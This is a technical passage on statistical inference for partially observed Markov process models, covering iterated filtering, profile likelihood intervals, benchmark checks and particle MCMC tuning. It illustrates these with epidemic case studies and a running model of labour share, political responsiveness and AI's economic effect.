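| $\sigma_x$, $\sigma_z$, $\tau_E$, $\tau_P$ | Logarithm | Every year |
| $x(0)$, $z(0)$ | Original (already logits) | Once, at the start of each pass |

The couplings stay on their original scale because a logarithm would force them to be positive and so rule out resistance in advance.

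The initial states $x(0)$ affect the model directly only at the start, so the algorithm perturbs them only then, once per pass. Perturbing them in later years would just add noise, because the new values would not affect the simulation and the filter could not use the data to select among them. Because the initial states get only one step per pass, that step should be larger. In the cholera searches, Ionides and colleagues began with steps of 0.2 for the initial values and 0.1 for everything else.

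The same reasoning applies to $\alpha$, since only the last two figures in the series carry direct information about it. If $A$ is about 0.41 in those years, process noise alone gives $\alpha$ a standard error of about 0.06. Random steps with a standard deviation of 0.02 in all 40 years would accumulate to a standard deviation of about 0.13 per pass, twice the standard error, and nearly all of that movement would happen when the data could not correct it. If the algorithm perturbs $\alpha$ only before the last two figures, the accumulated standard deviation is about 0.03. pomp lets the analyst specify such a schedule.

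### Retuning for a short series

King and colleagues use steps of 0.02 on the log or logit scale and halve them over 50 passes. An analyst who copies these numbers for a shorter series will perturb the parameters less in each pass, because independent steps of size $\delta$ at each of $N$ observations add up to a standard deviation of $\Delta = \delta\sqrt{N}$ per pass. For $\delta = 0.02$, this is 0.49 over 600 months but only 0.13 over 40 years.

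Forty years of data may barely constrain $\tau_E$. If its log-likelihood curve has a width of $q = 2$ on the log scale, the formula for the normal case implies that the swarm needs about 19 passes to cover 99% of the distance to the maximum with $\Delta = 0.49$, and about 73 with $\Delta = 0.13$, even if the steps never shrink. A search of 50 passes with shrinking steps would then stop well short of the maximum, but it might look finished because the parameter values would hardly be changing.

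The analyst can enlarge the steps about fourfold, to 0.08, or keep them at 0.02, use about four times as many passes and shrink the steps four times more slowly. Larger steps distort the model more within each pass, since the steps let a supposedly constant parameter vary from year to year. Extra passes are probably the better choice, because a pass through 40 years needs only a fifteenth as many simulation steps as a pass through 600 months.

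Geometric cooling, which shrinks the steps by the same percentage on every pass, also limits how far the swarm can move. If the steps start at 0.02 and halve every 50 passes, a parameter that the data do not influence will move by a standard deviation of only 0.75 on the log scale, or roughly a factor of two, in a series of 40 yearly observations, however long the search continues. With 600 monthly observations, the factor is almost 20.

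Chen and colleagues recommend slower cooling, with step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. The variances of these steps sum to infinity, so the swarm can in principle still reach any part of the parameter space. They tested this with a seven-parameter model on UK COVID-19 data from March to July 2020, which had 120 daily figures each for cases and deaths. Each of the 50 runs used 5,000 particles and 2,000 passes.

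When the steps shrank much faster, in proportion to $t^{-1.1}$, the runs settled on different parameter values and implied reproduction numbers far from published estimates. The runs agreed much better with the slow schedule, although one parameter was still changing after 2,000 passes. Averaging the estimates over the last 500 passes removed most of the remaining variation. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that they found the highest peak of the likelihood, but the implied reproduction numbers were close to the published ones. Among these real examples, this series is the closest in length to an annual one, and it took 20 times as many passes as the cholera searches.

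### Many starts and a fresh likelihood

A single search can stop at a local maximum, so King and colleagues advise drawing many starting points from a box that contains every remotely sensible parameter value. In their measles example, the best of 20 searches from one starting point reached a log-likelihood of −112.2, while searches from across the box reached −104.3. For the running example, the box should include negative and positive values of both couplings. A hundred searches, each with 5,000 particles and 100 passes, would simulate two billion yearly steps in total, about as many as three or four of the cholera searches. Four times as many passes would still be feasible.

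The software reports a log-likelihood for the last pass, but the analyst should not use it. It is for a model whose parameters still vary randomly from year to year, and the search often uses too few particles to estimate it accurately. The analyst should instead run several ordinary particle filters at each end point, with the parameters fixed. For the two-state example, the grid can compute the log-likelihood almost without error.

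Picking the highest of many noisy estimates creates a further bias. If all 100 searches end at equally good parameters, and one filter run estimates each log-likelihood with a standard deviation of 0.9, the highest estimate will be about 2.3 above the average by chance alone. This exceeds the drop of 1.92 that marks the edge of a 95% interval. Evaluating the leading candidates again with new random numbers removes the advantage of those whose first estimates were high by chance.

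If the end points differ in likelihood, some searches failed, and the analyst needs more passes, slower cooling or more particles. If they have nearly the same likelihood but very different parameters, the search has probably worked, but the data cannot separate those values. With 40 yearly figures, the analyst should expect the second pattern for $\alpha$ and perhaps for the couplings. Reporting only the best end point would hide it.

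### Gradients from automatic differentiation

IF2 gets close to a maximum quickly but is slow to locate it precisely. Gradient methods are better at this last step, if a usable gradient is available. Automatic differentiation, which is used to train neural networks, computes the exact gradient of a program's output by applying the chain rule to every operation. It fails on an ordinary particle filter because the chain rule does not account for the jumps that resampling causes in the estimated likelihood.

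Tan, Abkemeier and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Differentiation for Inference on Partially Observed Markov Process Models*, avoid this problem by holding the resampling choices fixed. They run the filter at the current parameter values and record which particles survive. For slightly different values, they keep the same survivors and multiply their weights by the ratio of the new measurement density to the old one. At the current values every ratio equals one, so the likelihood estimate is unchanged, but the slopes of the ratios supply the missing part of the gradient.

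The corrections accumulate from year to year, which makes the gradient very noisy in a long series. Tan and colleagues therefore discount older corrections. Without discounting, the gradient is almost unbiased but erratic, and discarding each correction immediately makes it stable at the expense of bias. Intermediate discount factors gave the most accurate gradients in a cholera model. Less noise builds up over a series of 40 observations, so it should need less discounting.

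On their own, the gradients worked well near the maximum but often failed to reach it because of local optima and saddle points. Tan and colleagues' best method starts with iterated filtering and then switches to gradients. It beat IF2 on the cholera model and beat a panel version of iterated filtering on a 38-parameter model of the water flea *Daphnia*. The method needs no formula for the transition density, but the simulator's output must change smoothly with the parameters when the random numbers stay the same. The running example meets this condition, but an agent-based model in which a worker either keeps or loses a job usually does not.

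### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation allows for the noise in the log-likelihood estimates and is designed to need few filter runs. It fits a smooth statistical surface, a Gaussian process, to the log-likelihoods computed so far, runs the next filter at a point where the surface is high or still very uncertain, and then refits. Kitagawa tested this on the linear model from the earlier comparison with the Kalman filter, with the process-noise variance as the only unknown. He searched variances from 0.005 to 0.025 and repeated the search 100 times.

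With the best settings, the typical error in the estimated variance was 0.0007 after ten iterations and 0.0005 after 100. With the worst settings, it was 0.012, more than half the width of the search range, and did not improve between iterations 10 and 100. The most important setting was how far the surface spreads information from one parameter value to its neighbours.

In the good cases, the search error was much smaller than the statistical uncertainty, since variances of 0.010 and 0.025 both fitted the data acceptably. For a short series, ten well-placed filter runs may therefore locate a single parameter as precisely as the data warrant. Kitagawa leaves models with several parameters to future work. With ten unknown parameters, a surface needs many more points to locate the maximum, so IF2 remains the more practical starting point.

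## Putting intervals on the estimates and checking the fit

An estimate of $\beta = 0.5$ means little if $\beta = 0$ fits the data almost as well, so the analyst needs an interval of values that the data do not rule out. Calculating this interval involves assuming that the model is correct, so the analyst also has to check whether the model describes the data.

### Building a profile likelihood

Iterated filtering can compute a profile likelihood, the best likelihood attainable for each fixed value of one parameter. For the coupling $\beta$ in the running example, the steps are:

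1. Choose about 20 values of $\beta$, some of them negative.
2. Fix $\beta$ at one of these values by setting its random steps to zero.
3. Search over the other nine unknowns from several starting points, drawn from the region where earlier searches found high likelihoods.
4. Evaluate each end point with ordinary particle filters and keep the best log-likelihood.
5. Repeat for the other values of $\beta$.

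With ten searches per value, each using 5,000 particles and 100 passes, this takes four billion simulated yearly steps. Using only one search per value is risky. In a December 2025 version of their course on pypomp, the Python counterpart of the pomp software, King and colleagues ran one search at each of five evenly spaced values of one parameter. The log-likelihoods were −216.9, −158.9, −118.6, −190.2 and −107.9. A true profile is normally smooth, so the search at the fourth value almost certainly failed.

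The search in step 3 matters because the other parameters can compensate for a change in $\beta$. Holding them at their best estimates would make the interval too narrow. Their changes along the profile are also worth recording. If $\gamma$ falls steadily as $\beta$ rises, the data probably determine little more than the product $\beta\gamma$. The analyst can then get a rough profile for the product from the same runs by computing $\beta\gamma$ at every end point and keeping the highest log-likelihood near each value. *Mechanistic models for panel data* uses this shortcut, a "poor man's profile", for products of parameters and reports that it approximates the true profile reasonably well.

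The profile becomes an interval through a large-sample approximation. With plenty of data, the profile log-likelihood near its peak is close to a parabola,

$$\ell(\beta) \approx \ell(\hat\beta) - \frac{(\beta - \hat\beta)^2}{2\,\mathrm{SE}^2},$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the best estimate and SE its standard error. The estimate is also approximately normal, so it lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true value 95% of the time. At that distance, the parabola is $1.96^2/2 = 1.92$ below its peak. All values of $\beta$ within 1.92 log units of the peak therefore form an approximate 95% interval. The same rule works for a lopsided profile, where it gives a lopsided interval. If the profile never drops by 1.92 on one side, the data set no limit on that side.

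### Smoothing a noisy profile

A drop of 1.92 log units is hard to locate when every point on the profile has a Monte Carlo error of one log unit or more. *Monte Carlo profile confidence intervals* (Ionides, Breto and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Monte Carlo adjusted profile, which fits a smooth curve through the points by local quadratic regression and reads the interval off the curve. According to *A tutorial on panel data analysis using partially observed Markov processes* (2024), this helps because neighbouring points act as repeated measurements, and their scatter around the curve shows the size of the Monte Carlo error.

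The method then widens the interval. The curvature at the peak gives the statistical standard error, $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{stat}}$, and the scatter gives a Monte Carlo standard error for the position of the peak, $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{mc}}$. Adding the two variances changes the cutoff from 1.92 to

$$\delta = 1.92\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{mc}}^2}{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{stat}}^2}\right).$$

In a model of HIV transmission in Michigan, Ionides and colleagues found that the Monte Carlo error was about half the statistical error, which raised the cutoff to 2.35. In a polio model for many US states, the Monte Carlo error was larger than the statistical error, and the cutoff was 13.6. The polio interval was almost three times as wide as it would have been with the exact likelihood.

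They also tested the method on simulated sets of 50 observations. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93.4% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the exact profile intervals, and were 12.5% wider on average than the exact ones. An annual series is often about that long, but these observations were independent draws from a distribution with only two unknown parameters. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the method would perform on 40 dependent years with ten unknowns.

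Smoothing cannot remove a bias that changes along the profile. If the filter underestimates the log-likelihood by an extra 0.5 units for each standard error increase in $\beta$, the peak shifts to a value of $\beta$ that is half a standard error too low. A given slope in the bias moves the peak further when the profile is flatter, so this is a particular concern for short series. For the two-state running example, the analyst can avoid both the bias and the noise by computing the likelihood on a grid.

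### The 1.92 cutoff with 40 years of data

The 1.92 cutoff relies on a large-sample approximation, and 40 years of data is not a large sample. Having few observations per parameter only modestly reduces the intervals' coverage by itself. In a linear regression with 40 observations and five coefficients, where coverage can be calculated exactly, the 1.92 cutoff gives intervals that contain the true value about 93% of the time. A cutoff of 2.23 would raise this to 95%.

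In the running example, slow recovery in politics causes more trouble. Suppose $\gamma$ is zero, the measurements are exact, and the true recovery rate $\rho$ is 0.1. A standard approximation then puts the average estimate from 40 years of data at about 0.145. The profile would be centred too high, and the cutoff does not correct for that. The noise standard deviations also cause trouble because they cannot be negative. If the true measurement noise is close to zero, its estimate will often be exactly zero, and the parabola no longer applies.

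Only two yearly changes inform the effect of AI, $\alpha$. If the process noise is normal and the other parameters are known, its profile log-likelihood is still an exact parabola. But two observations are too few for the noise to average out, so the interval depends entirely on the assumed shape of the noise distribution. A recession in either year would directly shift the estimate of $\alpha$.

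A parametric bootstrap replaces the theoretical cutoff with a simulated one. Carnegie Mellon University's *Simulation for Inference I* describes the principle as simulating from a good model and treating each simulation just like the data. To test one value of $\beta$, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Fix $\beta$ at that value and take the other parameters from the corresponding point on the profile.
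2. Simulate 1,000 artificial data sets of 40 years each.
3. Fit the model to each data set twice, once with $\beta$ fixed and once with $\beta$ free, and record the difference in log-likelihood.
4. Use the difference that only 5% of the data sets exceed as the cutoff. The value of $\beta$ belongs in the interval if the drop in the real profile is smaller than this.

Repeating this along the profile gives the whole interval. A faster version simulates only at the best estimate and uses the resulting cutoff at every point on the profile. The course supplement *Bootstrap methods for constructing standard errors and confidence intervals* also simulates near the best estimate, but to learn how the estimator behaves and how often its interval contains the true value.

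The computing time is manageable on a grid. Judging by Kitagawa's two-state test, one likelihood evaluation covering 40 years should take about 0.2 seconds. If a fit needs 500 evaluations, 2,000 fits would take about two days on one processor core, or about an hour on 50.

The bootstrap corrects for the length of the series but not for a wrong model. If democracy experts repeat their errors from year to year but the simulations contain only independent errors, the simulated cutoff will be wrong too.

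### Measles in Consett

*Lesson 2* of the pypomp course (King, Ionides and He, 2026) works through an example with 53 weekly counts of measles cases from Consett in 1948, only slightly longer than an annual series. The town had 38,820 inhabitants, and the counts add up to 521 cases. In the model, people move from susceptible to infected to recovered, and doctors report, on average, a fixed share of the infections.

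King and colleagues fixed the population size, the amount of measurement noise and the average infectious period, which they set at 3.5 days, assuming that clinical studies support this value. They estimated the transmission rate, the reporting rate and the share of the town that was susceptible at the start. Their local search reached a log-likelihood of −112.2, while their global search reached −104.3. This gap is about four times the 1.92 cutoff, so an interval built around the local peak would have been useless.

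The adjusted profile gave an initially susceptible share of 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.95. The upper end, printed as 0.9500, is probably the edge of the grid rather than a point where the likelihood dropped. The worked solution *Exercise*, which estimates every parameter except the population size, supports this reading with an interval from about 0.054 to 1. The data therefore rule out only small susceptible shares.

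The best estimate, 56% susceptible, also depends heavily on how much the profile is smoothed, so it is misleading without its interval. In a version of the lesson dated five days earlier, King and colleagues smoothed the profile more heavily and obtained 32%, with an interval from 25% to 91%. The interval changed much less than the estimate, as one would expect when the top of the profile is nearly flat.

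Outside evidence contradicts the fit more seriously. Almost every child caught measles at the time, so births over many years indicate how many infections occurred. Comparing births with reported cases gives a reporting rate of about 60% for Consett, which implies roughly 870 infections in the 1948 outbreak. But the fitted susceptible share of 56% means about 21,000 people could catch the disease. The fitted model implies a large, mostly unreported outbreak, and *Exercise* finds that only reporting rates below 33% are compatible with the counts.

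King and colleagues then fixed the reporting rate at 60% and estimated the infectious period instead. The log-likelihood fell by only 1.1 units, to −105.4, with the same number of estimated parameters. But this fit requires an infectious period of more than a week, which conflicts with the clinical assumption of three to four days. They conclude that at least one of the model's assumptions is inconsistent with the data.

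The counts alone would not have revealed the problem, because the two versions fit them almost equally well. The interval from 0.20 to 0.95 describes uncertainty within a model that is probably wrong, and better computing would not change that. Birth records exposed the error in Consett, but nobody has a comparable record of human influence over government.

### Cholera models and a simple benchmark

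A log-likelihood has no natural scale, so −104.3 is neither good nor bad by itself. One way to judge it is to compare it with the log-likelihood of a benchmark, a simple statistical model that contains no theory. *Informing policy via dynamic models* (Wheeler, Rosengart and colleagues, 2023) does this for three models of the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010. Expert teams had built the models to advise on vaccination. In the benchmark, the expected number of cases each week is a constant plus a multiple of the previous week's number. For the regional models, the paper fits a separate benchmark to each of Haiti's ten departments.

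The table compares them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is minus twice the log-likelihood plus twice the number of estimated parameters. Lower values are better.

| Model | Original fit | Refit | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, with process noise | at least 6,102 | 5,486 | 5,585 |
| Regional, without process noise | 58,747 | 43,927 | 36,961 |
| Regional, with process noise | 67,723 | 34,734 | 35,945 |

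All three original fits were worse than their benchmarks. The third model's score exaggerates how poor its original fit was, because its team had fitted only part of the data, but the refit was also much better on that part. After refitting, both models with process noise fit better than their benchmarks, while the model without it still fit much worse. Most of the improvement in the national model came from running iterated filtering for longer. Wheeler and colleagues refitted the third model with an iterated version of the block particle filter, which let them fit the linked regions together.

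The original study used its poorly fitting models to conclude that only an extensive nationwide vaccination campaign would eliminate cholera, but Haiti then had no confirmed cases from February 2019 to September 2022. The refitted models gave a moderate probability that the disease would disappear, partly because their forecasts started at the latest estimated state instead of at the beginning of the epidemic. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that they had the benefit of hindsight, and that a model can fit well and still predict poorly.

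None of the 32 papers on Haiti in their literature review had used a benchmark of this kind. In their view, a model doesn't have to beat every benchmark, because a purely statistical model has the easier task of fitting the data without explaining them. But a model that falls far short of the benchmarks is missing something substantial.

### Simulations, single observations and outside knowledge

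The most common check is to plot simulations from the fitted model next to the data, but it is a weak one. The original Haiti simulations looked similar to the data even though the likelihoods were far below what the same models could achieve. A stricter check is to choose a specific feature of the data and measure how often the simulations reproduce it.

King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, fitted a model with process noise to weekly cases from the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa and compared the data with 500 simulations. The overall trends matched, but the simulated counts varied more from week to week. For Guinea, Liberia and the region as a whole, the correlation between successive weeks was higher in the data than in almost all the simulations. The model for Sierra Leone passed this test but did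 less well on stricter ones. King and colleagues suspected that Ebola was spreading through scattered local hotspots, while the model assumed that everyone mixed evenly.

Comparing the model's log-likelihood with the benchmark's for each observation can also show which periods the model fits badly. Comparison with a benchmark showed that the third Haiti model could not explain the rise in cholera after Hurricane Matthew in 2016, and Wheeler and colleagues added parameters for the hurricane.

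Finally, the estimates should make sense given other evidence. In the Haiti model without process noise, the best estimate for how long immunity lasts was 140 billion years. Wheeler and colleagues do not take this as evidence of permanent immunity. The model left out other possible causes of the decline in cases, such as local vaccination and better hygiene, so the immunity estimate also reflected their effects. An estimate of $\alpha$ could likewise reflect the effects of globalisation or weaker unions, and the error would be harder to notice because the value would look more plausible.

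Agreement with outside evidence is more encouraging when the fit did not use that evidence. The national Haiti model used no rainfall data, yet its estimated seasonal pattern of transmission resembled that of rainfall, which other studies had linked to cholera.

### Smooth series and false precision

In the Ebola study, King and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of fitting a model without process noise to cumulative case counts. They simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of measurement noise, then fitted the model to both the weekly and the cumulative counts. The estimates of the transmission parameter were accurate on average with both kinds of counts, but the nominal 99% intervals from the cumulative counts contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

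The intervals were too narrow because an error in one week's count remains in every later cumulative total, but the fitting method treats the errors as independent. Cumulative curves are also smooth, so the estimated measurement noise was far too small and the fit looked excellent.

Someone studying the labour share can make the same mistake without summing the data. If the labour share behaves like a random walk, each year's level is already a sum of past shocks. When an analyst fits a straight line by least squares to 40 years of a random walk with no underlying trend, I calculate roughly that the nominal 95% interval for the slope contains the true value, zero, only about a fifth of the time. Smoothing the series first, for example with a five-year average, makes the errors still more dependent. The process noise in the running example guards against this mistake, so there is good reason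 to keep it even when a smooth curve passes close to every point.

### Checks that 40 annual figures allow

All of these checks are possible with 40 years of data, but most of them can detect only large errors.

A suitable benchmark for the running example predicts each series from its own previous value. It needs a constant, a multiplier and a noise standard deviation for each series, or six parameters against the running example's ten. With the usual small-sample correction, AIC favours the running example only if its log-likelihood is about five units higher. (Both must cover the same years, so if the benchmark takes the first year as given, the running example's first term has to go too.)

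Five units is a lot to expect from such a short series. Suppose the labour share falls steadily by nine points over the period, and political responsiveness has process noise of 0.9 points a year. A true coupling of $\gamma = 0.5$ would add only about one unit over the benchmark. The running example could easily lose to the benchmark even if it were correct, so a narrow loss is weak evidence against it, but a loss by 20 units would be a clear warning.

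Simulation checks have the same limitation. The correlation between successive yearly changes has a standard error of about 0.16, so only a difference of 0.3 or more from the simulations would stand out. Errors that democracy experts repeat from one year to the next would probably go unnoticed. The analyst should also choose a few features to compare in advance, such as the largest one-year fall, because comparing dozens will turn up a mismatch by chance.

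Single-year predictions are somewhat more useful. If the model is right, about two of the 40 labour-share figures should fall outside their 95% prediction ranges, and five or more would do so only about 5% of the time. The analyst can look up what happened in the badly predicted years. If most were recession years, the process noise probably needs a distribution with heavier tails, which would widen the interval for $\alpha$.

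Comparing the estimates with outside knowledge is probably the strongest check available. The estimated measurement noise for the labour share should not be smaller than its typical revisions. The analyst can also convert the couplings into the time a deviation takes to double. A doubling time of three years would be hard to reconcile with decades in which both indicators moved slowly. But a fact used to fit the model can't also be used to check it. If past revisions set the lower limit for $\tau_E$ during the fit, an estimate consistent with them is no longer evidence for the model.

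The effect of AI, $\alpha$, is the hardest part to check. Epidemic modellers can hold back recent data and see whether the model predicts them. But in a series that ends in 2025, only two yearly changes carry information about $\alpha$, so holding them back would leave no data to estimate it.

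## Sampling the posterior with particle MCMC

A profile likelihood leaves out anything the analyst knew beforehand. Particle MCMC includes that knowledge as a prior and draws samples from the posterior. For the running example, the analyst has to specify a prior for all ten unknowns.

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a random walk through parameter values. Each proposed step is accepted or rejected by a rule that makes the walk visit every region in proportion to its posterior probability. After enough steps, the fraction of steps at which $\beta$ is positive approximates the posterior probability that $\beta$ is positive. The standard rule, Metropolis–Hastings, requires the likelihood at each proposed point. Andrieu and co-workers proposed particle marginal Metropolis–Hastings, which replaces that likelihood with a particle filter's estimate.

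### The steps of the algorithm

1. Choose starting values $\theta$, run a particle filter and store its likelihood estimate $\hat L(\theta)$.
2. Propose new values $\theta'$ by adding a random step to $\theta$.
3. Run a new particle filter at $\theta'$ to get $\hat L(\theta')$.
4. Compute the ratio
$$r = \frac{p(\theta')\,\hat L(\theta')}{p(\theta)\,\hat L(\theta)},$$
where $p$ is the prior density. (If steps in one direction are more likely than steps back, $r$ needs a correction factor.)
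5. Accept $\theta'$ with probability $r$, or with certainty if $r$ exceeds 1, and store its likelihood estimate with it.
6. After a rejection, record $\theta$ once more and keep its old likelihood estimate. Return to step 2.

The analyst repeats this tens of thousands of times and discards the early part of the chain, which still depends on the starting point. Each run of the filter can also supply one hidden path, so the same chain gives a posterior for $E$ and $P$ in every year.

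### An exact posterior from noisy estimates

It may seem that errors in the likelihood must distort the result. They don't, because the filter's estimate is unbiased. Doucet, Pitt and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient implementation of Markov chain Monte Carlo*, show this by treating the filter's random numbers $u$ as extra unknowns. If $m(u)$ is their density, the algorithm is an ordinary Metropolis–Hastings walk over pairs $(\theta, u)$, with a target proportional to

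$$p(\theta)\, m(u)\, \hat L(\theta, u).$$

The proposal draws fresh random numbers from $m$, so $m$ cancels from the acceptance ratio and leaves the $r$ of step 4. Integrating the target over $u$ then gives the distribution of $\theta$ alone:

$$p(\theta)\int m(u)\,\hat L(\theta,u)\,du = p(\theta)\,L(\theta).$$

The integral averages the likelihood estimate over all possible runs of the filter, and this average equals the true likelihood. The right-hand side is therefore proportional to the exact posterior for any number of particles.

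The chain has to keep its old likelihood estimate. By the same formula, $u$ has density $m(u)\hat L/L$ given $\theta$ under the target, which favours runs that overestimate the likelihood. Rerunning the filter at the current $\theta$ would draw $u$ from $m$ instead, and the chain would no longer target the exact posterior.

The cost of this exactness is that a lucky overestimate makes the chain stick. Suppose the current estimate is 20 times too high. A proposal with the same posterior density has an estimate that is right on average, so the chain accepts it with a probability of at most 1 in 20, and it will probably repeat the same parameter values for 20 steps or more. The guarantee holds only for a chain that runs long enough, and a stuck chain can look like a sharply peaked posterior. (The cholera chains that failed to converge had the same theoretical guarantee.)

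### Choosing the number of particles

With more particles, the chain sticks less often but each step takes longer. Three papers from 2012 to 2015 looked for the best compromise, assuming that the error in the log-likelihood is normal and that its variance halves when the number of particles doubles. The first, by Pitt and co-workers, put the best standard deviation of this error at 0.92. Doucet and colleagues arrived at about 1.0 if the chain would move efficiently with the exact likelihood, 1.7 if it would move slowly anyway, and 1.2 if the analyst doesn't know which applies. *On the efficiency of pseudo-marginal random walk Metropolis algorithms* (2013) studied random walks with normally distributed steps. *Efficiency of delayed-acceptance random walk Metropolis algorithms* (2015) gives the optimum for those walks as a variance of about 3.3, or a standard deviation of 1.8, at which the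 chain accepts about 7% of proposals.

In practice most users aim for a variance of about 1, because too few particles do more harm than too many. The table shows this for normal errors. The third column is the chance of accepting a proposal exactly as good as the current values. For a standard deviation $\sigma$, this is $2\Phi(-\sigma/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column uses a bound from *Variance bounds and robust tuning for pseudo-marginal Metropolis–Hastings algorithms* (Sherlock, 2024), which says that noise multiplies the number of steps needed by up to about $2e^{\sigma^2}\Phi(\sigma/\sqrt2)$.

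| Standard deviation of log-likelihood | Particles, relative to 0.9 | Chance of accepting an equally good proposal | Total computing time, relative to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 72% | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| 1.7 | 0.28 | 23% | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.13 | 8% | 39 |

In Sherlock's simulations the bound was too pessimistic when the noise was large, so the last figure probably exaggerates the penalty.

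Sherlock's main correction is that the bound depends on the variance of the likelihood estimate itself, relative to its squared mean, rather than on the variance of its logarithm. The two are close when the errors are small but can otherwise differ enormously. In Sherlock's example, the estimate divided by the true likelihood has density $2/(1+w)^3$ for $w \ge 0$. Its mean is 1, so the estimate is unbiased, but its variance is infinite because very large values are too common. Averaging two such estimates gives a log-likelihood variance of 1.14, which looks almost ideal under the old rule. Yet the chain gets stuck at the rare huge estimates for so long that its averages don't converge at the usual rate, and the analyst would see no sign of this in the log-likelihoods.

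Sherlock therefore recommends a relative variance of about 1.5 for the likelihood estimates. To estimate it, the analyst runs the filter many times at one sensible parameter value and divides the sample variance of the likelihood estimates by the square of their mean. If the result keeps jumping as runs are added, the filter needs improving before the chain starts. The new rule also covers filters that sometimes return a likelihood of zero, for which the variance of the log-likelihood is undefined.

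For the running example, the rough formula from the discussion of particle numbers, $(1+99/J)^{40}-1$, reaches 1.5 at about 4,300 particles. A bootstrap filter has finite variance here if $\tau_E$ and $\tau_P$ have lower limits, because no weight can exceed the peak of the measurement density. Guided proposals lack this protection, because a particle far from the centre of a proposal that is too narrow can receive an almost unlimited weight.

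A chain of 100,000 steps with 4,300 particles simulates 17 billion years, about as many steps as one of the failed cholera chains. A grid is again the better choice for the two-state model. Each evaluation takes 0.2 seconds, so 100,000 steps take less than six hours on one processor core, and the chain can't get stuck on a likelihood estimate that is too high by chance.

### Particle Gibbs, correlated estimates and gradients

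Andrieu and co-workers also proposed particle Gibbs, which alternates between drawing parameters given a hidden path and drawing a new path given those parameters. It draws the new path with a particle filter in which one particle must follow the old path. Drawing the parameters is easy in the running example because, once $x$ and $z$ have values for every year, the model's two yearly equations are linear regressions with coefficients $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$.

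The second step can fail because resampling leaves few distinct histories for the early years. The old path always survives, so the new path often copies its early part and the chain hardly moves. *A Note on Particle Gibbs Method and its Extensions and Variants* (2020) reports that the number of particles has to grow in proportion to the length of the series, so computation grows with the square of the length.

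Ancestor sampling, described in *Particle Gibbs with Ancestor Sampling* (2014), largely removes this problem. Each year, the algorithm attaches the later part of the old path to the history of a randomly chosen particle. It chooses each particle with probability proportional to the particle's weight times the transition density from its state to the old path's next state. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2022) describes this as a small change to the algorithm that lets the chain move much more freely. But like guided proposals, ancestor sampling requires a formula for the transition density.

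Correlated methods keep the basic algorithm but reuse most of the random numbers. Golightly and Sherlock (2020), in *Augmented pseudo-marginal Metropolis-Hastings for partially observed diffusion processes*, describe a version that stores the filter's random numbers as normal draws $u$ and proposes

$$u' = c\,u + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a fresh set of normal draws and $c$ is close to 1, for example 0.99. The old and new estimates then tend to be too high or too low together, and much of the error cancels in the acceptance ratio. The analyst can use fewer particles, enough to keep the variance of the log ratio near 1.

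Resampling makes the estimated likelihood jump, which weakens the correlation. Sorting the particles by their states helps, though less so with many hidden quantities or large measurement noise. Golightly and Sherlock avoid resampling by treating the hidden states at the observation times as additional unknowns, which made sampling more than ten times as efficient in several of their tests. Correlation can also make a chain with infinite variance usable. Sherlock ran such a chain 50 times for a million steps each, and the spread between the runs stabilized only in the correlated version.

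Better filters and better proposals can save even more computing. In Scharth and Kohn's *Particle Efficient Importance Sampling* (2013), a filter that used the whole data series to guide its particles needed only 10 particles to match a bootstrap filter with 15,000. The data were 5,797 daily returns on IBM and General Electric shares. For a cholera model, Tan and colleagues used their gradient estimates to propose the chain's steps. In a preliminary test, the chain explored the model's trend parameter better than particle Metropolis–Hastings.

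### Forty years of HIV in North Carolina

In *Bayesian Inference of Reproduction Number from Epidemiological and Genetic Data*, Gill, Koskela and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a series as long as the running example's. They estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, for HIV-1 in North Carolina in every year from 1981 to 2019. The hidden state was the number of infected people and an infection rate that drifted at random. They fixed the average duration of infection at ten years because the data might not be enough to estimate it separately from the infection rate.

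Their yearly prevalence figures covered only 2010 to 2019. For earlier years they relied on a family tree of 1,850 virus sequences collected between 1997 and 2019. Traced back in time, the tree's branches merge quickly when the virus is spreading fast among few people, so the timing of the mergers gives information about years without case data.

Three parameters remained: how much the infection rate varied from year to year, the share of cases reported, and the number of infections in 1980. Even with so few, the 2012 tuning rule gave 50,000 particles. That was the maximum Gill and colleagues had set, so the likelihood estimates were probably noisier than the rule's target. They ran four chains for 48 hours each. The chains averaged about 26,000 steps and accepted 7.2% of proposals, against a target of 10%.

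The reproduction number was above 1 from 1981 to 1987, close to 1 until 2003, and above 1 again from 2004. Its 95% intervals were 0.95 wide on average in the years with only genetic data and 0.25 once prevalence figures were available. Adding the prevalence data therefore cut the uncertainty by almost three-quarters, although the later years may also have been easier to estimate for other reasons.

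The parameter estimates are less convincing. The posterior mean of the reporting share was 99.6%, whereas outside evidence suggests that 87% of Americans with HIV know they have it. Because the prior was flat between 0 and 1, the high estimate came from the model and data. A mismatch between them is a likely cause.

The estimate for 1980 has the opposite problem. Gill and colleagues report a posterior mean of 3,846 infections, but their prior has a mean of about 3,880 and a standard deviation of about 180. They say the posteriors of all three parameters look considerably different from the priors, which they take as a sign of learning from the data. For this parameter, the mean barely moved, so 3,846 is weak evidence about 1980.

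### When the posterior is the prior

The same thing can happen to a coupling in the running example. Suppose the analyst gives $\beta$ a normal prior with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.10, while the data alone would give an estimate of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.50. If the likelihood is also normal in shape, the precisions (one divided by the variance) add up:

$$\frac{1}{0.10^2} + \frac{1}{0.50^2} = 100 + 4 = 104.$$

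The posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{104}$, or 0.098. The data contribute 4 of the 104 units of precision, so the posterior mean moves 4% of the way from the prior mean to the data's estimate, from 0.20 to 0.21.

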